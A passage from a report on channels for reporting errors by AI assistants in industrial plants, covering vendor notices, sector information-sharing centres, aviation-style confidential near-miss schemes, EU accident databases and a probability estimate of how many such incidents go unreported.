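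A vendor can't warn anyone about a fault until it knows about it, and it may worry that a notice will help someone sue it. Operators could address both problems in the contract by requiring the vendor to send notices and agreeing to report errors in return.

### Sector information-sharing centres

Companies in some industries exchange warnings about cyber threats through information sharing and analysis centres, such as the E-ISAC for North American electricity companies and WaterISAC for American water utilities. A centre can remove the reporting company's name before passing a warning on. It can also use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show how widely recipients may share the warning.

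An isolated plant could phone such a centre or send a report from an office computer. The centre's analysts might then notice that three utilities had the same problem. But these centres mainly deal with attacks, and their staff may not know what to do with a wrong diagnosis that no attacker caused.

CISA's voluntary reporting form has a similar limitation. According to Mascellino, the version released in November 2026 asks whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider threat, none of which describes the compressor accident. A federal programme for critical infrastructure can protect the information companies report from public disclosure, which would address one of the operator's main worries.

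American companies also rely on a 2015 law that legally protects them when they share information about cyber threats. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that the law was due to expire in December 2026 and that three dozen business groups were pressing Congress to renew it. Even if Congress does, the law probably wouldn't cover a report about a model's unintentional mistake, because it protects the sharing of threat indicators and defensive measures.

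### Confidential near-miss reports

Aviation has the best-known scheme for learning from mistakes that caused no accident. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in the United States have been able to send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names and other identifying details before publishing anything. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a penalty for it. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

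A similar scheme for AI in plants would need an organisation that understands both language models and industrial processes and has no power to punish anyone. It would also need to decide whose secrets to protect. A pilot can describe a near miss without revealing much about the airline, but an engineer's report could contain the employer's control logic. A fixed form with the fields listed above would reduce this risk, and the operator could check the form before it left the site. Because the operator could also block the form at that stage, staff would need another way to report serious concerns.

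Removing identifying details is also harder for plants than for aircraft. Thousands of aircraft of the same type fly similar routes, while a country may have only one plant that makes a certain chemical. A report detailed enough to explain the process might identify the plant. The scheme would work best for faults that don't depend on the process, such as clock errors, misread units or invented readings.

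The FAA's promise not to punish people is valuable because the agency could otherwise suspend their licences. An engineer who followed an assistant's bad advice is more likely to fear discipline from the employer, or legal action after an injury. Employers can promise not to discipline honest mistakes, as in the site rule for the maintenance agent, but protection in court would need legislation.

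Seveso III lets EU countries tell the Commission about near misses of particular technical interest. The Commission publishes these and other accident reports in a public database called eMARS, without naming the plants. A national authority could report an AI near miss involving dangerous chemicals this way, if the operator told the authority about it.

### AI incident databases and the lack of plant cases

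The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor collect reports of harm from AI. Both rely heavily on news stories, so they capture events that journalists can see, such as car crashes and chatbot scandals. An assistant's error on a night shift at an isolated plant would probably never appear in either. The Commission wants the EU's serious-incident reports to align with the OECD's framework, which should make it easier to compare official reports with public ones once the EU duties take effect.

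The AI Incident Database contains some factory accidents. In one, from 2015, a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Germany crushed a contractor to death. It was a conventional industrial robot, and Volkswagen blamed human error. No public record appears to describe a language-model agent causing damage in an air-gapped plant. The bleed-valve trip was an equipment fault, and in the Mexican water-sector case an outside attacker used the AI.

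The lack of cases is most likely because few such agents exist and the known ones can only give advice. But damage could also stay hidden, because staff might not realise the agent was involved and the company would often have no duty to tell anyone.

A lack of public incidents proves little about how often errors occur, as a rough calculation shows. If 200 plants use an assistant and each has one damaging error every ten years, there are 20 errors a year in total. If one in 50 becomes public, we would expect 0.4 public cases a year, with a 67% chance of none. If errors were ten times as frequent, the chance of none would fall to about 2%, so a year with no public cases would be fairly good evidence against such a high rate. But that conclusion depends on the reporting rate. If only one error in 1,000 became public, there would be an 82% chance of no public cases in a year even at the higher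 error rate.
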